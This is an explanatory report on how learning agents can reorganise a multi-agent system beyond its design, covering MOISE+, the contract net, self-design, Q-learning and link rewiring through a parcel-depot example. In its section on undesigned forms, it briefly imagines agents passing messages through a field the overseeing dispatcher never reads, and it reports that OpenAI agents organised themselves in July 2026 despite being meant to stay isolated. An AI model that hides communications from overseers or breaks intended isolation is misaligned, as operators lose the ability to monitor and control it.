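# Can learning agents reorganise a multi-agent system into forms its designer never specified?

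## What an agent organisation is and how it can change

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that share an environment and affect one another's work. Engineers build such systems for jobs that span many places or skills, such as tracking vehicles through a field of sensors, balancing the load on a computer network, or turning customer reviews into a business report. Most of these systems have an organisation, much as a firm does. A designer decides which agent does what, which agents may talk to each other and which may give orders to others. Since the early 1980s, researchers have looked for ways to let a system choose and adjust its organisation while it runs. Whether learning agents can go further, and end up in an organisation that no designer specified, is a harder question, in large part because it is difficult to decide what would count as an answer.

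### Agents, learning and organisation

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. It can be as simple as a simulated ant that follows a scent trail. Many current agents are built around a large language model. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes these as repeatedly observing, reasoning and acting, commonly with role instructions, tools and a memory.

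A learning agent is one whose behaviour changes with experience. *Introduction to Multi-Agent Simulation* (2008) distinguishes agents whose rules stay fixed from agents whose rules can change. Training can change an agent's parameters, the numbers inside its model that determine how it responds. An agent can also learn while its parameters stay the same, by accumulating notes or a conversation history that it reads before it next acts. An operator can undo this second kind of learning by deleting the notes or history, but a change in parameters is usually harder to undo.

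Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, define an agent organisation as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern a system's behaviour. They add that every multi-agent system has one, though it may be implicit and informal. Agents that organise themselves are therefore always changing an existing organisation, and anyone who reports that they did so should describe the earlier one.

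Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002), in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, offer a more exact vocabulary. Their model, MOISE+, is a notation in which a designer can write an organisation down. A role is a set of constraints that an agent accepts when it joins a group in that role. Between roles run links of three types. An acquaintance link lets the holder of one role keep a representation of the holder of another, a communication link lets it send messages, and an authority link lets it control the other agent. Each stronger link implies the weaker ones:

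link(a, b, authority) ⇒ link(a, b, communication) ⇒ link(a, b, acquaintance)

The notation also covers the division of tasks. A shared goal breaks down into sub-goals, which the designer groups into missions. Obligations and permissions specify which missions each role must or may commit to.

Authority is the part that is easiest to confuse with the others, because the agent that gives orders usually also sees more and talks to more colleagues. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tried to isolate it by comparing two teams of language-model agents that each wrote a report on each of 43 laptops. Both teams had the same five roles (Researcher, Analyst, Writer, Critic and Manager) and the same tools, data and worker prompts. In one team the Manager could make a worker redo work, at most twice per report, and in the other it could only comment. Before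 any revision, the two teams' texts were statistically indistinguishable. The team whose Manager could only comment ended up scoring slightly higher on usefulness, 4.72 against 4.62 on a five-point scale, as judged by a panel of language models. The team with the stronger Manager used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text a model processes. The comparison does not isolate authority completely, since the stronger Manager also read the team's whole shared record, while the other read only the latest piece. Still, changing the Manager's authority raised token use by about half while the roles and the task stayed the same.

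### A depot with five agents

Consider a parcel depot with one dispatcher agent and four courier agents, each of which drives a van. The designer has written the following organisation:

- Roles: one dispatcher and four couriers. All five agents run software that can fill either role, but no agent holds both at once.
- Links: the dispatcher and every courier can exchange messages. Couriers can also message each other, for the sole purpose of arranging to hand over a parcel.
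- Authority: the dispatcher can give orders to the couriers. No courier can give orders to anyone.
- Division of tasks: the dispatcher sorts the parcels and plans the day. Each courier delivers in one zone of the town: north, south, east or west.
- Rules: a courier must take the parcels that the dispatcher allots to it and must report every delivery. It may ask for a handover when its van is full.

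In the MOISE+ notation, the links are link(dispatcher, courier, authority), link(courier, dispatcher, communication) and link(courier, courier, communication), with exactly one dispatcher and exactly four couriers. The ban on an agent holding both roles would not need a separate line, because Hübner and colleagues treat two roles as incompatible unless the designer declares otherwise.

This list is the depot's specified organisation. Its observed organisation is the pattern an outsider finds in what the five agents actually do, and the two can differ even when nothing has broken down. Suppose a month of messages shows that three of the couriers keep using their handover requests to ask the east courier about traffic, and that they follow its advice over the dispatcher's plan. The east courier is then an adviser in the observed organisation, a role that the specified organisation doesn't include.

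Picard, Hübner and colleagues make the same point in *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2009) with the example of a school. The school has documents that describe how it is organised, but a visitor who watches it may observe a different organisation. This gap can exist even when the notation is very explicit. Hübner and colleagues assume autonomous agents that decide for themselves to take up a role, and the MOISE+ paper leaves open how an agent comes to obey or ignore the role's rules. This matters for the question of undesigned organisations, because checking whether the specification was edited does not establish whether anything changed in the vans.

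### Where the organisation sits

Picard and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by two properties. One is the place where the organisation comes from. In an agent-centred system the designer writes the behaviour of individual agents, and the organisation exists only as a pattern that appears once they interact. In an organisation-centred system it exists as an explicit description, which constrains the agents from above. The other property is awareness, meaning whether the agents hold any representation of the organisation they work in. Both properties come in degrees, so plenty of real systems sit on a border. With one example in each cell, and a version of the depot to match, the grid looks like this:

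| | Agents unaware of the organisation | Agents aware of the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-centred | Ant colony. Depot: vans with no dispatcher, each steering away from streets that another van has just served | Contract net. Depot: vans bid for parcels and know something about their neighbours |
| Organisation-centred | INGENIAS. Depot: the designer builds the roles into each van's code | MOISE+. Depot: the agents can read the list of roles and rules and reason about it |

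An ant has no internal description of its colony. Ants leave scent where they walk, other ants respond to it, and an observer watching from above sees a short path form between nest and food.

The contract net, which Smith (1980) designed in *The Contract Net Protocol*, is a scheme for sharing out work in a network of processors. A node with a task to give away announces it. Idle nodes suited to the task rank the announcements they have received and bid on one. The announcing node compares the bids and awards the contract, becoming the manager for that contract, while the winner becomes the contractor. In Smith's traffic-sensing example, the managers have computing power but no sensors, so they choose sensor nodes that are well spread over their area, while each sensor node selects the nearest manager. A contract needs both sides to choose each other, and each chooses by its own criteria.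 The design does not fix which nodes are managers and which are contractors. A node often plays both roles at once in different contracts, and a contractor can split its task, announce the pieces and become a manager itself. Each node deals only with announcements, bids and neighbours, and none has information about the whole tree of contracts.

INGENIAS is a method for engineering agent software in which the organisation is defined at the design stage. Picard and colleagues describe this category inconsistently. In one passage, the agents know nothing of the organisation and simply comply, as if the constraints were part of their code. In another, they can reason about the organisation while running but cannot modify it. In both accounts, a courier in such a depot cannot edit its own role. MOISE+ keeps the description of the organisation available while the system runs, so agents can consult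 it and, in some systems that use MOISE+, change it.

Learning is not one of the two properties, and a system can reorganise without it. An ant colony reorganises its traffic though no ant learns anything, and contract-net nodes change roles repeatedly under fixed rules. Showing that a system adapts its organisation therefore does not show that learning caused the change. The rows of the grid also differ in how far a designer can check the system's behaviour in advance. Agent-centred designs tend to give up that ability in exchange for adaptability.

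### Reorganisation, self-organisation and emergence

Two terms for organisational change follow from the grid, reorganisation and self-organisation. In reorganisation, as Picard and colleagues define it, an agent inside the system, a human designer or another program changes the organisation by working on an explicit representation of it, because the present organisation does not produce adequate behaviour. In self-organisation, agents inside the system have only local information and no view of the organisation as a whole. They change their own neighbours, influence or speciality, or the environment, and this indirectly changes the organisation. If the dispatcher edits the zone map so that the north courier also covers part of the east, the depot has reorganised. If each courier independently drifts towards the streets where it delivers fastest, until the zones no longer match the map, the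 depot has self-organised.

Researchers do not use "self-organisation" consistently. In *Self-organization in multi-agent systems*, Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos (2005) say that a system self-organises whenever it changes its organisation during execution without an explicit command from outside. They call this strong when there is no central control inside the system either, and weak when there is, as with a termite queen whose scent determines how far from her the workers build their arches. The dispatcher's edit to the zone map is weak self-organisation by that usage but reorganisation by the 2009 definition, even though Gleizes co-wrote both papers. In *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015) restate the 2009 definition as order arising in an initially disordered system. This adds a condition that the depot could never meet, because it was orderly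 from the start. The narrow 2009 sense is more useful for this report's question because it picks out cases where nobody, inside or outside the system, chose the result. It is harder to apply to language-model agents, since a courier built on such a model may see only its own messages and still work out, in plain words, that the depot has become a hierarchy.

Emergence is distinct from self-organisation, though the two often appear together. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues use the term only for a structure, behaviour or function that an observer can see in the whole system but could not have derived from its parts. The phenomenon must be novel in the sense that describing it generally takes different concepts from those that describe the parts. They also report a test that an engineer can apply to code, by which a function is emergent if the program does not depend on any knowledge of that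 function. Their 2006 overview, *Self-Organisation and Emergence in MAS*, describes robots that carry boxes between two rooms joined by two corridors, each too narrow for two robots to pass. The robots perceive only what is near them and have no assigned direction, yet each corridor ends up carrying one-way traffic. The overview also notes that emergence and self-organisation can each occur without the other.

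Emergent and undesigned are also different properties. A programmer of artificial ants usually wants the short path and chooses rules that they hope will produce it, so the path is emergent but fully intended. Conversely, five language-model agents might discuss their problems, vote and appoint an inspector. No designer planned that, but anyone who reads the transcript can follow every step, and little of it could be called irreducible.

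Picard and colleagues distinguish three types of change by how much of it the designer has planned. The designer fully scripts a predefined change, as when a football team agrees beforehand to switch formation in the thirtieth minute. The depot might have a rule that on Saturdays the west courier also serves the south. In a controlled change, the designer does not know when the change will happen or what the outcome will be, but supplies a procedure for monitoring the system, drawing up alternatives when it performs badly, and selecting one and putting it into effect. The dispatcher might do this whenever late deliveries pass some threshold.

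The same paper lists several difficulties with controlled change, all of which also arise when a company restructures. Poor results may have nothing to do with the organisation. If the organisation is at fault, the problem may be the set of roles or only which agents fill them. An agent whose role has been removed may also still have commitments to fulfil from that role. Alternative organisations can come from a library of ready-made ones or from a search that constructs them on demand. A library is limited to what somebody put into it. A search can produce an organisation the designer has never seen, but the space of possibilities is very large.

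In an emergent change, the designer has no overall strategy for detecting or repairing a bad organisation. The agents have only the ability to detect problems from their local view and act on them. The action may be built in, or the agent may learn it while running, which is the most direct way for learning to change the organisation. One mechanism that Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues survey is reinforcement, in which rewards make a behaviour more frequent and punishments make it less frequent. An observer can then find that agents that began alike have specialised in different roles.

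### What "never specified" can mean

How a change came about does not determine how new its result is. An emergent change can end in an arrangement the designer had already specified, and a controlled search can produce a very unusual one. Judging how new the result is requires comparing it with the specification. A simple way to do this is to describe the observed organisation using only the terms in which the designer wrote the specified one. The claim that agents reached a form nobody specified can then mean three different things.

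Reorganisation may mean reassignment, where the roles and links stay as designed and different agents fill them. For example, if the dispatcher's computer fails, the south courier might take over as dispatcher, and the old dispatcher might drive the southern van after its restart. The designer's diagram would need only two names swapped. Reassignment is useful and may be hard to learn, but it does not change the structure.

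A form the designer never specified may be a rearrangement, meaning a new structure made entirely from the kinds of role and link the designer provided. Suppose couriers were meant to hand over to each other only when a van was full. Over some weeks, handovers become the normal route, so that the east courier carries almost everything to the middle of town and the other three collect it there. Every agent is still a dispatcher or a courier and every message is of a permitted type, but the designer would still be surprised by the resulting structure. Strict hierarchies can change in a similar way. Horling and Lesser mention work that starts from a pure tree of command and adds direct links across it, so that messages don't have to go up and down the tree.

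Or it may mean a new kind of structure, in which the agents create a role, channel, rule or rank that the design had no place for. Suppose some parcels arrive damaged, and the couriers begin to refuse any handover that the north courier has not checked. The north courier stops delivering and spends its day checking. The system now has an inspector, a mark that shows a parcel has passed, and a right of refusal that conflicts with the dispatcher's orders. Describing any of these would require adding terms to the designer's vocabulary. The same would be true if couriers discovered a free-text field on the delivery form, meant for customers, and used it to leave each other messages that the dispatcher never reads. The main reason to take this possibility seriously in real systems is that OpenAI agents organised themselves in July 2026, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated.

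By this test, a single contract in the contract net involves only reassignment, because Smith defined the roles of manager and contractor and the nodes take turns filling them. When contractors subcontract parts of their work, they form a tree whose shape nobody specified, which counts as rearrangement. However long the system runs, it will not add a role that Smith did not define, such as an auditor.

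Some cases will be borderline. The east courier might start giving orders to the west courier, although the design gives authority links only to the dispatcher. If the east courier is in effect a second dispatcher, the design's terms can still describe the organisation. If it takes orders from the dispatcher and gives its own to others as a standing arrangement, the depot has gained a middle rank, which those terms cannot describe. Designs that tell agents to name their own roles are also hard to classify, because the designer has deliberately left a blank. A role that an agent invents to fill the blank has new content, but the designer had already made a place for it, so it is weaker evidence than a role that appears where the design had no blank.

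The test compares an organisation only with one designer's specification, so a form can pass it and still be familiar from human life, as quality inspectors are. Horling and Lesser's survey includes hierarchies, teams, coalitions, federations and markets, and researchers who design teams of language-model agents openly borrow from management. *OrgAgent* (2026) is subtitled "Organize Your Multi-Agent System like a Company". *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) formally defines an organisation as a set of roles, an assignment of models to those roles, a coordination mechanism, and a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. The roles come from Meredith Belbin's nine team roles and the coordination mechanisms from Henry Mintzberg's five, both staples of management theory.

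Language models are trained on a great deal of this material. When agents built on them set up a manager and a review committee, they may well be reproducing patterns from text about firms, but the depot's designer would still have an unplanned committee to deal with. Familiarity with offices can also mislead observers into seeing a manager in a message log. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues that for a language-model agent a role is a function prompted by the task rather than a fixed post. If so, the "manager" in the log may have filled that role for only one message.

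## Agents that rewrite an explicit organisation

Agents can deliberately change their organisation if it exists as a description that they can read and edit while the system runs, and if that description guides their behaviour. If a designer has built each courier's duties into its code, an agent that rewrites the depot's list of roles won't change what the couriers do. MOISE+ keeps the description separate from the agents' code, and its inventors later worked out how a system could use it to rewrite its own organisation.

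### The depot in MOISE+

A MOISE+ specification has three parts. One of them, the structural specification, contains the roles, the links, and the groups in which agents play the roles. The depot needs a single group, which is well formed when it has one dispatcher and four couriers. Roles can inherit from each other. For example, the designer might define an abstract role of driver, which no agent plays directly, and give it a communication link to the dispatcher. The courier role would inherit that link, and so would a night-driver role added later.

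The functional specification is a tree of goals. For the depot it could begin like this:

day's parcels delivered = parcels sorted, day planned, (north served ∥ south served ∥ east served ∥ west served)

A comma means that one goal comes after another, and ∥ means that agents can pursue the goals at the same time. The operator | marks alternatives, so a courier with a full van either hands parcels over or drives back to the depot. Each plan can have a success rate, which the system updates with experience. In the depot, sorting and planning form one mission, and each zone is a separate mission for exactly one agent.

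The deontic specification holds the obligations and permissions:

obl(dispatcher, planning, any time)
per(courier, north, any time), and the same for the other three zones

The dispatcher must therefore commit to planning, while the couriers may decide among themselves who takes which zone. Only these lines connect the structure to the goals, so an agent can change either the delivery plan or the roles without changing the other, and then adjust the lines.

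Hübner and colleagues also separate the specification from the organisational entity, their term for the agents that hold its roles and missions at a given moment. If the north and south couriers swap zones, the entity changes but the specification does not, so the swap is a reassignment. Adding a place for a fifth courier changes the specification.

### Four phases of a reorganisation

So and Durfee (1993), in *An Organizational Self-Design Model for Organizational Change*, listed four tasks for a system that redesigns itself: monitor the present organisation, design alternatives, evaluate them and select one, and put it into effect. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2004), in *Using the MOISE+ for a Cooperative Framework of MAS Reorganisation*, assigned these tasks to roles in a dedicated organisation, which they wrote in MOISE+. A Monitor looks for problems, Designers propose changes and a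 Selector chooses between them. An OrgManager, with authority over every agent in the system, implements the chosen change, and a Historian records each change. The scheme covers only changes to the specification.

**Monitoring.** The Monitor can draw on the record of achieved goals, the success rates of plans and the Historian's log. If it decides that the organisation is at fault, it sends the OrgManager a description of the problem. To separate such faults from failures with other causes, Hübner and colleagues use four sets of possible behaviour: E is what the environment allows, S what the structure allows, F what the shared plans cover, and P what would achieve the system's purpose. A system is well organised only if at least one behaviour belongs to all four:

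E ∩ S ∩ F ∩ P ≠ ∅

Suppose parcels for the north of the town keep arriving late. If a flood has closed the only bridge, nothing in P is possible in the present environment, and no edit to the organisation will help. If the north courier could finish on time by ordering the east courier to meet it halfway, but has no authority link to do so, the structure needs editing. If the structure permits two short rounds a day but the plans provide for only one long round, the plans need editing. A Monitor that counts late parcels would record the same number in all three cases.

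In the design phase, the OrgManager passes on the description of the fault and invites Designers. Some are outside experts, who must produce a proposal once they accept. Others are ordinary members of the system, such as couriers, who know the work first-hand and may produce a proposal if they wish. Each proposal is a plan that lists edits in order, such as adding a role, removing a mission or altering an obligation. The order matters because a plan that deletes the courier role before creating its replacement leaves four vans without duties until the new role exists. The phase can also fail because no Designer thinks of a good alternative.

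The Selector receives the plans and returns one of them. It needs a criterion for comparing organisations that have never run. To provide one, So and Durfee derived equations that predict performance on a very simple task, adding up a list of numbers. For 16 numbers that each take one unit of time to add, and messages that also take one unit, they predicted 16 units for an agent working alone, 14 for a binary tree of agents and 12 for one agent with eight helpers. If a message takes three units, the lone agent still needs 16, but the tree needs 32 and the agent with helpers 30. The best organisation therefore depends on message time, which is a property of the network rather than the task. Few real tasks have such simple equations, and So and Durfee considered only a few types of task and organisation because they could not cover every combination.

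**Implementation.** The OrgManager carries out the chosen plan step by step, which puts the new specification in force. The change can disrupt work in progress. A courier whose role is removed at noon, for example, may still have a dozen parcels to deliver. In 2004 Hübner and colleagues knew of no current work that addressed this problem. *S-Moise+* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2005) describes software that stands between the agents and the rest of the system and refuses forbidden changes. Under its rules an agent can give up a role only when it has finished the role's missions, and it can finish a mission only when every goal in it is satisfied or declared impossible. A reorganisation plan that followed these rules would have to wait for the courier's parcels. This protects the customers, but one van stuck in a ditch could hold up the whole reorganisation until its driver declares the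 deliveries impossible.

The same software enforces all of the specification except the authority links. Hübner and colleagues thought that enforcing these would probably require changes to how the agents reason. So even if the OrgManager gave the north courier authority over the east courier, the east courier could still ignore the north courier's orders. The framework, now called Moise, is part of JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems. It still pairs a readable specification with software that enforces it.

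### A soccer team that learned which changes to make

Hübner and colleagues tested the 2004 scheme on a simulated team of five soccer robots. The robots took their roles, areas of the field and goals from a MOISE+ specification, which a separate set of agents could edit during the match. Each match lasted 120,000 simulation steps.

| Phase | How the soccer team carried it out | Learned or programmed |
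|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | One Monitor called for a reorganisation every 24,000 steps, whatever the score | Programmed |
| Design | Nine Designers each made their own standing proposal, such as larger areas for the players or a formation with three attackers | Programmed |
| Selection | One Selector chose a proposal or left the organisation alone | Learned |
| Implementation | The OrgManager carried out the chosen plan of changes | Programmed |

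The Selector was the only learning agent, and what changed with experience was a table of numbers. It used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. For each situation s and each choice a, the table held an estimate Q(s, a) of how much the team stood to gain. After every reorganisation the Selector corrected the estimate for its previous choice:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

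The reward r was the number of goals the team had scored since that choice minus the number it had conceded. The term with the maximum adds the value of the best choice in the next situation, s′, discounted slightly (γ = 0.9) because it lies in the future. The learning rate α, which sets how far one result can move the estimate, began at 0.2 and fell by 0.0001 with each match.

In 2,000 matches against the best team that came with the simulator, the Selector needed about 480 to learn a good sequence of changes. It was still experimenting heavily at that point. The share of choices it made at random started at 50% and fell by 0.01 percentage points per match, to about 45% at match 480 and 30% at the end.

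The result covers only one opponent. The team was also not compared with one that found a good formation and kept it, so the gain could have come from leaving a poor starting organisation rather than from changing organisation during play. The Selector's input consisted only of the score and which of the five decision points the match had reached. It left out the team's current formation, although the effect of an edit can depend on the edits before it.

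Even so, the experiment shows how learning can lead a system to an organisation that nobody wrote down. With ten options at each of five points, there are 100,000 possible sequences of edits in a match. Many probably produce the same organisation, but no programmer reviewed all the results. The robots could finish with a combination of formation, areas and goals that no Designer had proposed as a whole, although every part would come from one of the nine prepared proposals or the team's initial specification. In the terms of the depot example, the Selector learned a path to a rearrangement. A later framework, MOISE+MARL, combines the notation with members that also learn.

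### Agents that split, merge and diagnose themselves

When the members of a system reorganise it, So and Durfee call the process organisational self-design. They trace the idea to 1983 work by Daniel Corkill and Victor Lesser. Most such designs allow far fewer edits than MOISE+ does.

Ishida, Yokoo and Gasser (1990), in *An Organizational Approach to Adaptive Production Systems*, allowed two changes, splitting and merging. Their agents were production systems, programs made of if-then rules, which had to answer within a time limit while the demands on them changed. An overloaded agent split into several that worked in parallel, and when the load fell, agents merged and freed the hardware. In the depot, the east courier might divide its streets with a new courier in December and merge with it in January. Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo (1992), in *Organization self-design of distributed production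 systems*, added a formal record of which agents might need to interact and which had to. A record of this kind is necessary because, after a split, the neighbours must deal with two agents instead of one.

Load drives this process and the agents need not learn anything, but it can still produce roles that no designer specified. Splitting and merging move rules between agents without creating new ones, so after enough rounds an agent could hold half of one agent's rules and a third of another's.

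*Organizational self-design in semi-dynamic environments* (Kamboj and Decker, 2007) applies this approach to settings where conditions change slowly. A busy agent spawns another and hands over part of its work, and agents combine when there is less to do. The paper extends the earlier method to tasks whose results vary in quality, to resources other than processors, and to recovery from failures. In its tests, these agents performed better and more efficiently than agents using the contract net, and coped better with change. This is plausible because agents using the contract net negotiate each task afresh, while a lasting organisation can reuse its arrangements as long as new tasks resemble earlier ones.

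Load is a crude signal of what is wrong. *Using Self-Diagnosis to Adapt Organizational Structures* (Horling, Benyo and Lesser, 1999) describes agents that look for the cause. Each agent keeps a model, in a notation called TÆMS, of the tasks it could do and the agents it could work with. It plans from an edited copy of this model, which contains only the options that the current organisation leaves open. A diagnostic program inside the agent collects symptoms, such as a missed deadline, and follows a graph of possible causes to a more specific diagnosis, such as an overloaded transporter. The agent then edits the copy in response. For example, if two transporters are each running at half capacity to serve two factories, editing the factories' copies so that both use the same transporter frees the other for a new customer.

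Horling and colleagues tried this with four factories and four transporters that had to pass through doorways wide enough for only one at a time. In three runs of the scenario, the average delay for the most complicated product was 422.0 time units when the organisation stayed fixed, 118.9 when the agents could change which transporters they used, and 99.6 when they could also change routes. The largest improvement is partly due to a poor starting organisation, which the researchers acknowledge was arbitrary. Letting the agents change routes also made delays slightly longer for two of the five products.

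Horling and colleagues put their effort into diagnosis, and their agents carried out every reaction that the diagnosis suggested. This is almost the reverse of the soccer team, whose designers used a timer in place of diagnosis and put all the intelligence into selection. Learning played a small part in Horling's system. Transporters tried different probabilities of taking each route until they found some that caused few conflicts. The programmers supplied the possible diagnoses and reactions, so the system would have no remedy for a fault that nobody had anticipated.

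Designers sometimes limit agents to prepared organisations on purpose. Koehler-Bussmeier, Sudeikat and Wellershaus (2026) describe systems that switch between predefined organisational modes at run time, so that an operator can impose rules by restricting the available modes.

### How far editing can go

As Picard and colleagues point out, the organisational model defines the space in which agents search for new organisations. That space is large in MOISE+, where a plan of changes can add roles. The depot's agents could create the inspector who checks for damaged parcels by adding a role, a mission to check parcels, an obligation that links the two, and a step in the goal tree that puts the check before any handover. The depot's original specification had no inspector role, so this counts as a new kind of structure. But the designer chose a notation that lets agents add roles, and in that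 sense left room for the change.

The couriers could also adopt arrangements that an observer could describe but the notation cannot express. Suppose they come to accept that the north courier can overrule the dispatcher, but only about damaged parcels. A MOISE+ authority link connects two roles and has no field for subject matter, so the specification can record only full authority or none. The notation also has no link type for prices or degrees of trust.

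The agents' skills also limited what a reorganisation could change. In the soccer team, each goal in a mission corresponded to a routine that moved the robot. An agent could have added a goal for which no robot had a routine. The specification would still have been valid, but the robots' behaviour would not have changed.

Agents might get past the limits of the notation by editing the notation itself. Picard and colleagues come close to this idea when they suggest, as future work, that self-organising mechanisms could operate on the organisational model to explore new organisations and norms. If the depot's agents could add a type of link called "veto", adding the word would take one edit, but they would also have to decide what follows from it, such as whether a veto link implies a communication link as authority does. Both the enforcing software and the other agents would then have to act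 on it. Somebody would have to write new code for this unless the agents could define a veto completely in existing terms, for instance as a step in which the inspector approves each handover. In that case, the new word would be an abbreviation, and the agents could have reached the same organisation without it.

Agents that can program could write that code themselves. A general-purpose programming language can express any rule a computer can follow, so the notation would no longer limit them. But they would have to search a far larger space of organisations, most of them useless, and the designer would lose a way to check the result. S-Moise+ can prevent an agent from taking two incompatible roles because the agents cannot change the definition of "incompatible". Agents built on language models may need less new code, since they can read a definition of "veto" in plain English and try to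 follow it, although two agents might interpret it differently.

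## Agents that learn whom to work with

The soccer team's Selector learned to edit one description that governed every robot. Many networks of agents have no such description. Instead, each agent has a list of neighbours it can send work or messages to, and these lists together make up the organisation. If agents learn how useful their neighbours are and change their lists accordingly, the network self-organises.

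### The value of a link

An agent can learn what a link is worth by keeping a running estimate and correcting it after each experience. Gaston (2005), in *Organizational Learning and Network Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, a doctoral thesis that Marie desJardins supervised, gives the update as:

V(i, j) ← V(i, j) + β [W − V(i, j)]

Here V(i, j) is agent i's estimate of the value of its link to agent j, W is the latest result of having that link, and β is the learning rate. This is the Selector's Q-learning update without the term for later situations, so each result moves the estimate a fraction β of the way towards W.

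In the depot, suppose that each courier starts with only the dispatcher on its contact list, although the design permits couriers to message each other about handovers. When the north courier's van is full, the courier asks the dispatcher to find a colleague with room, which takes 9 seconds per job. Occasionally it asks the east courier directly, which takes 6 seconds. Keeping a colleague on the list adds 1 second to each job that goes to that colleague. The direct route would then take 7 seconds instead of 9, so a courier that knew these figures would add the east courier to its list at once.

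The courier has to learn them, however. If it starts by assuming that the direct route also takes 9 seconds, and β is 0.1, the first direct handover lowers its estimate to 9 + 0.1 × (6 − 9) = 8.7 seconds. After four direct handovers, the estimate is just under 8 seconds. The total including the link cost is then below 9, so the north courier adds the east courier to its list.

The other couriers have the same experience with each other. The depot began with four links in use, one from the dispatcher to each courier. Once each of the six pairs of couriers has added a direct link, all five agents are connected to one another and no handover passes through the dispatcher. The hierarchy has become a flat network for handovers, although no courier intended this and each was only saving 2 seconds per job. The dispatcher still sorts the parcels and plans the day, and the specification still gives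 it authority over the couriers.

Learning one link at a time is a compromise, because finding the best set of links is very hard. Gaston considered a simple model in which an agent's utility rises as it gets closer to others in the network and falls with each direct link it has. Even if the agent can see the whole network and no other agent changes its links, choosing its best links can be NP-complete, meaning no fast general method is known.

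### When a new neighbour makes old learning obsolete

The depot example treats each link separately. In practice, whether to send a job to one neighbour often depends on how busy the others are, so agents learn a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. A new neighbour adds a column for sending it work and splits each existing row into several, depending on how busy the new neighbour is. The old table no longer fits, but starting again after every new link would discard everything the agent had learned.

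An algorithm from 2007 lets agents rewire their network while they learn. Each agent either carries out a task itself or passes it to a neighbour. It keeps a table, Q, of the reward it expects from each action in each situation, and another, π, of the probability that it will choose that action. A learning rule called the Weighted Policy Learner shifts the probabilities towards actions with above-average rewards. Learning slows down when an agent is moving away from a stable policy and speeds up when it is approaching one.

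Agents that pass tasks on to others can propose new links. Suppose agent A keeps sending tasks to agent B, which passes most of them on to agent C. Each time B receives a task from A, there is a small chance that B suggests C to A as a neighbour, and B may then also drop the neighbour it uses least. A accepts the suggestion with a probability that depends on how many neighbours A already has. These rules are fixed, but they use what B has learned, because B finds its most and least used neighbours in its own π table.

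If A accepts, it copies B's expected rewards to C in its tables and divides B's share of the tasks equally between the two. In the depot, the north courier might send 60% of its surplus jobs through the dispatcher, at an expected 9 seconds each. If the dispatcher then suggests the east courier, the north courier would send 30% by each route and expect 9 seconds from both. The estimate for the east courier is too high, but it is a workable start, and ordinary learning corrects it towards 7 seconds. When an agent drops a neighbour, it deletes that neighbour's column and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. It also merges the situations that differed only in how busy that neighbour was, giving more weight to those it had met more often.

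The algorithm's designers tested it on a grid of 100 equally fast agents and averaged the results of ten runs. Tasks arrived either at the 16 agents in the centre or at the 36 agents on the edge, so the load was very uneven.

| Where tasks arrived | Network | Average time per task | Average times an agent passed a task on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Fixed | 45.0 | 4.86 |
| Centre | Rewired by the agents | 38.7 | 3.00 |
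| Edge | Fixed | 50.4 | 3.91 |
| Edge | Rewired by the agents | 45.3 | 2.88 |

The agents in the fixed networks were learning too, so the reductions of 14% and 10% in time per task come from the rewiring. Agents in the rewired networks also learned faster, because those far from where tasks arrived received them earlier and so gained experience. The rewiring slightly increased the number of messages about how busy each agent was. A simpler version, in which an agent replaces the middleman with the recommended agent and leaves its numbers unchanged, improved faster at first and ended only slightly worse.

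Kota, Gibbins and Jennings (2012), in *Decentralized Approaches for Self-Adaptation in Agent Organizations*, criticise the algorithm for assuming that there is only one kind of link, that links do not use up an agent's resources, and that an agent can add another as a neighbour without asking it.

### Rewiring to form teams

Gaston's 200 agents, connected by 300 links, had to form teams. Each agent had one of ten skills. Every two time steps a task arrived with ten places to fill, each for a randomly drawn skill, and only agents that formed a connected group could take it on. An agent that joined a team could not leave until the team had finished or the task had expired, so half-formed teams often blocked others. On fixed random networks, the agents formed teams for only about 14% of the tasks.

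To learn when to rewire, each agent kept one value for rewiring and another for doing nothing, and updated them by the change in its own success rate over the following 100 steps. It learned faster from losses (at a rate of 0.4) than from gains (0.05). Because doing nothing also had a value, an agent that benefited from other agents' changes could learn to leave its own links alone. To learn which link to give up, each agent used the link update above, with W equal to 1 when both agents had just been on a successful team and 0 otherwise. An agent that decided to rewire gave up its lowest-valued link. The neighbour at the other end then recommended its own most successful neighbour as a replacement, which guaranteed that the network stayed connected.

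With this method the agents formed about 55% more teams than on the fixed networks, but they still formed teams for only a little over a fifth of the tasks. The network developed hubs, each surrounded by many agents with fewer links. Nobody had planned which agents would become hubs. Successful agents received recommendations and gained links, which made them more successful.

Learning explains only part of this gain. Agents that rewired completely at random also did significantly better than those on fixed networks. The largest improvement came when Gaston added the recommendation rule, which he had written himself. When he changed the rule so that agents recommended their least successful neighbour, they did worse than agents that found new partners at random.

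Agents can also form more teams without changing the network. In *Local Strategy Learning in Networked Multi-Agent Team Formation*, Bulka, Gaston and desJardins kept the links fixed and let agents learn which teams to start or join. The learning agents completed significantly more tasks than agents that chose at random, so better results alone don't show that an organisation has changed.

### A hierarchy that steadies learning

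Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah (2010), in *Self-Organization for Coordinating Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, had the agents build a layer of supervisors above the working agents, whose links to each other stayed the same. The agents used the same Weighted Policy Learner to learn how to share out tasks, and the hierarchy was meant to help that learning succeed.

The agents decide who should share a supervisor by measuring how strongly they affect each other. The measure combines how often one agent's actions change another's situation with how well the other agent does afterwards. It ignores whether the effect is good or bad, so two agents that regularly cause each other trouble belong under the same supervisor as much as two that cooperate well. A shared supervisor can reduce the trouble between the first pair and keep the second pair cooperating.

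At the start, every agent is its own supervisor. Supervisors then trade subordinates in rounds:

1. Each supervisor tells neighbouring supervisors what its cluster would lose by giving up particular agents on the border between them.
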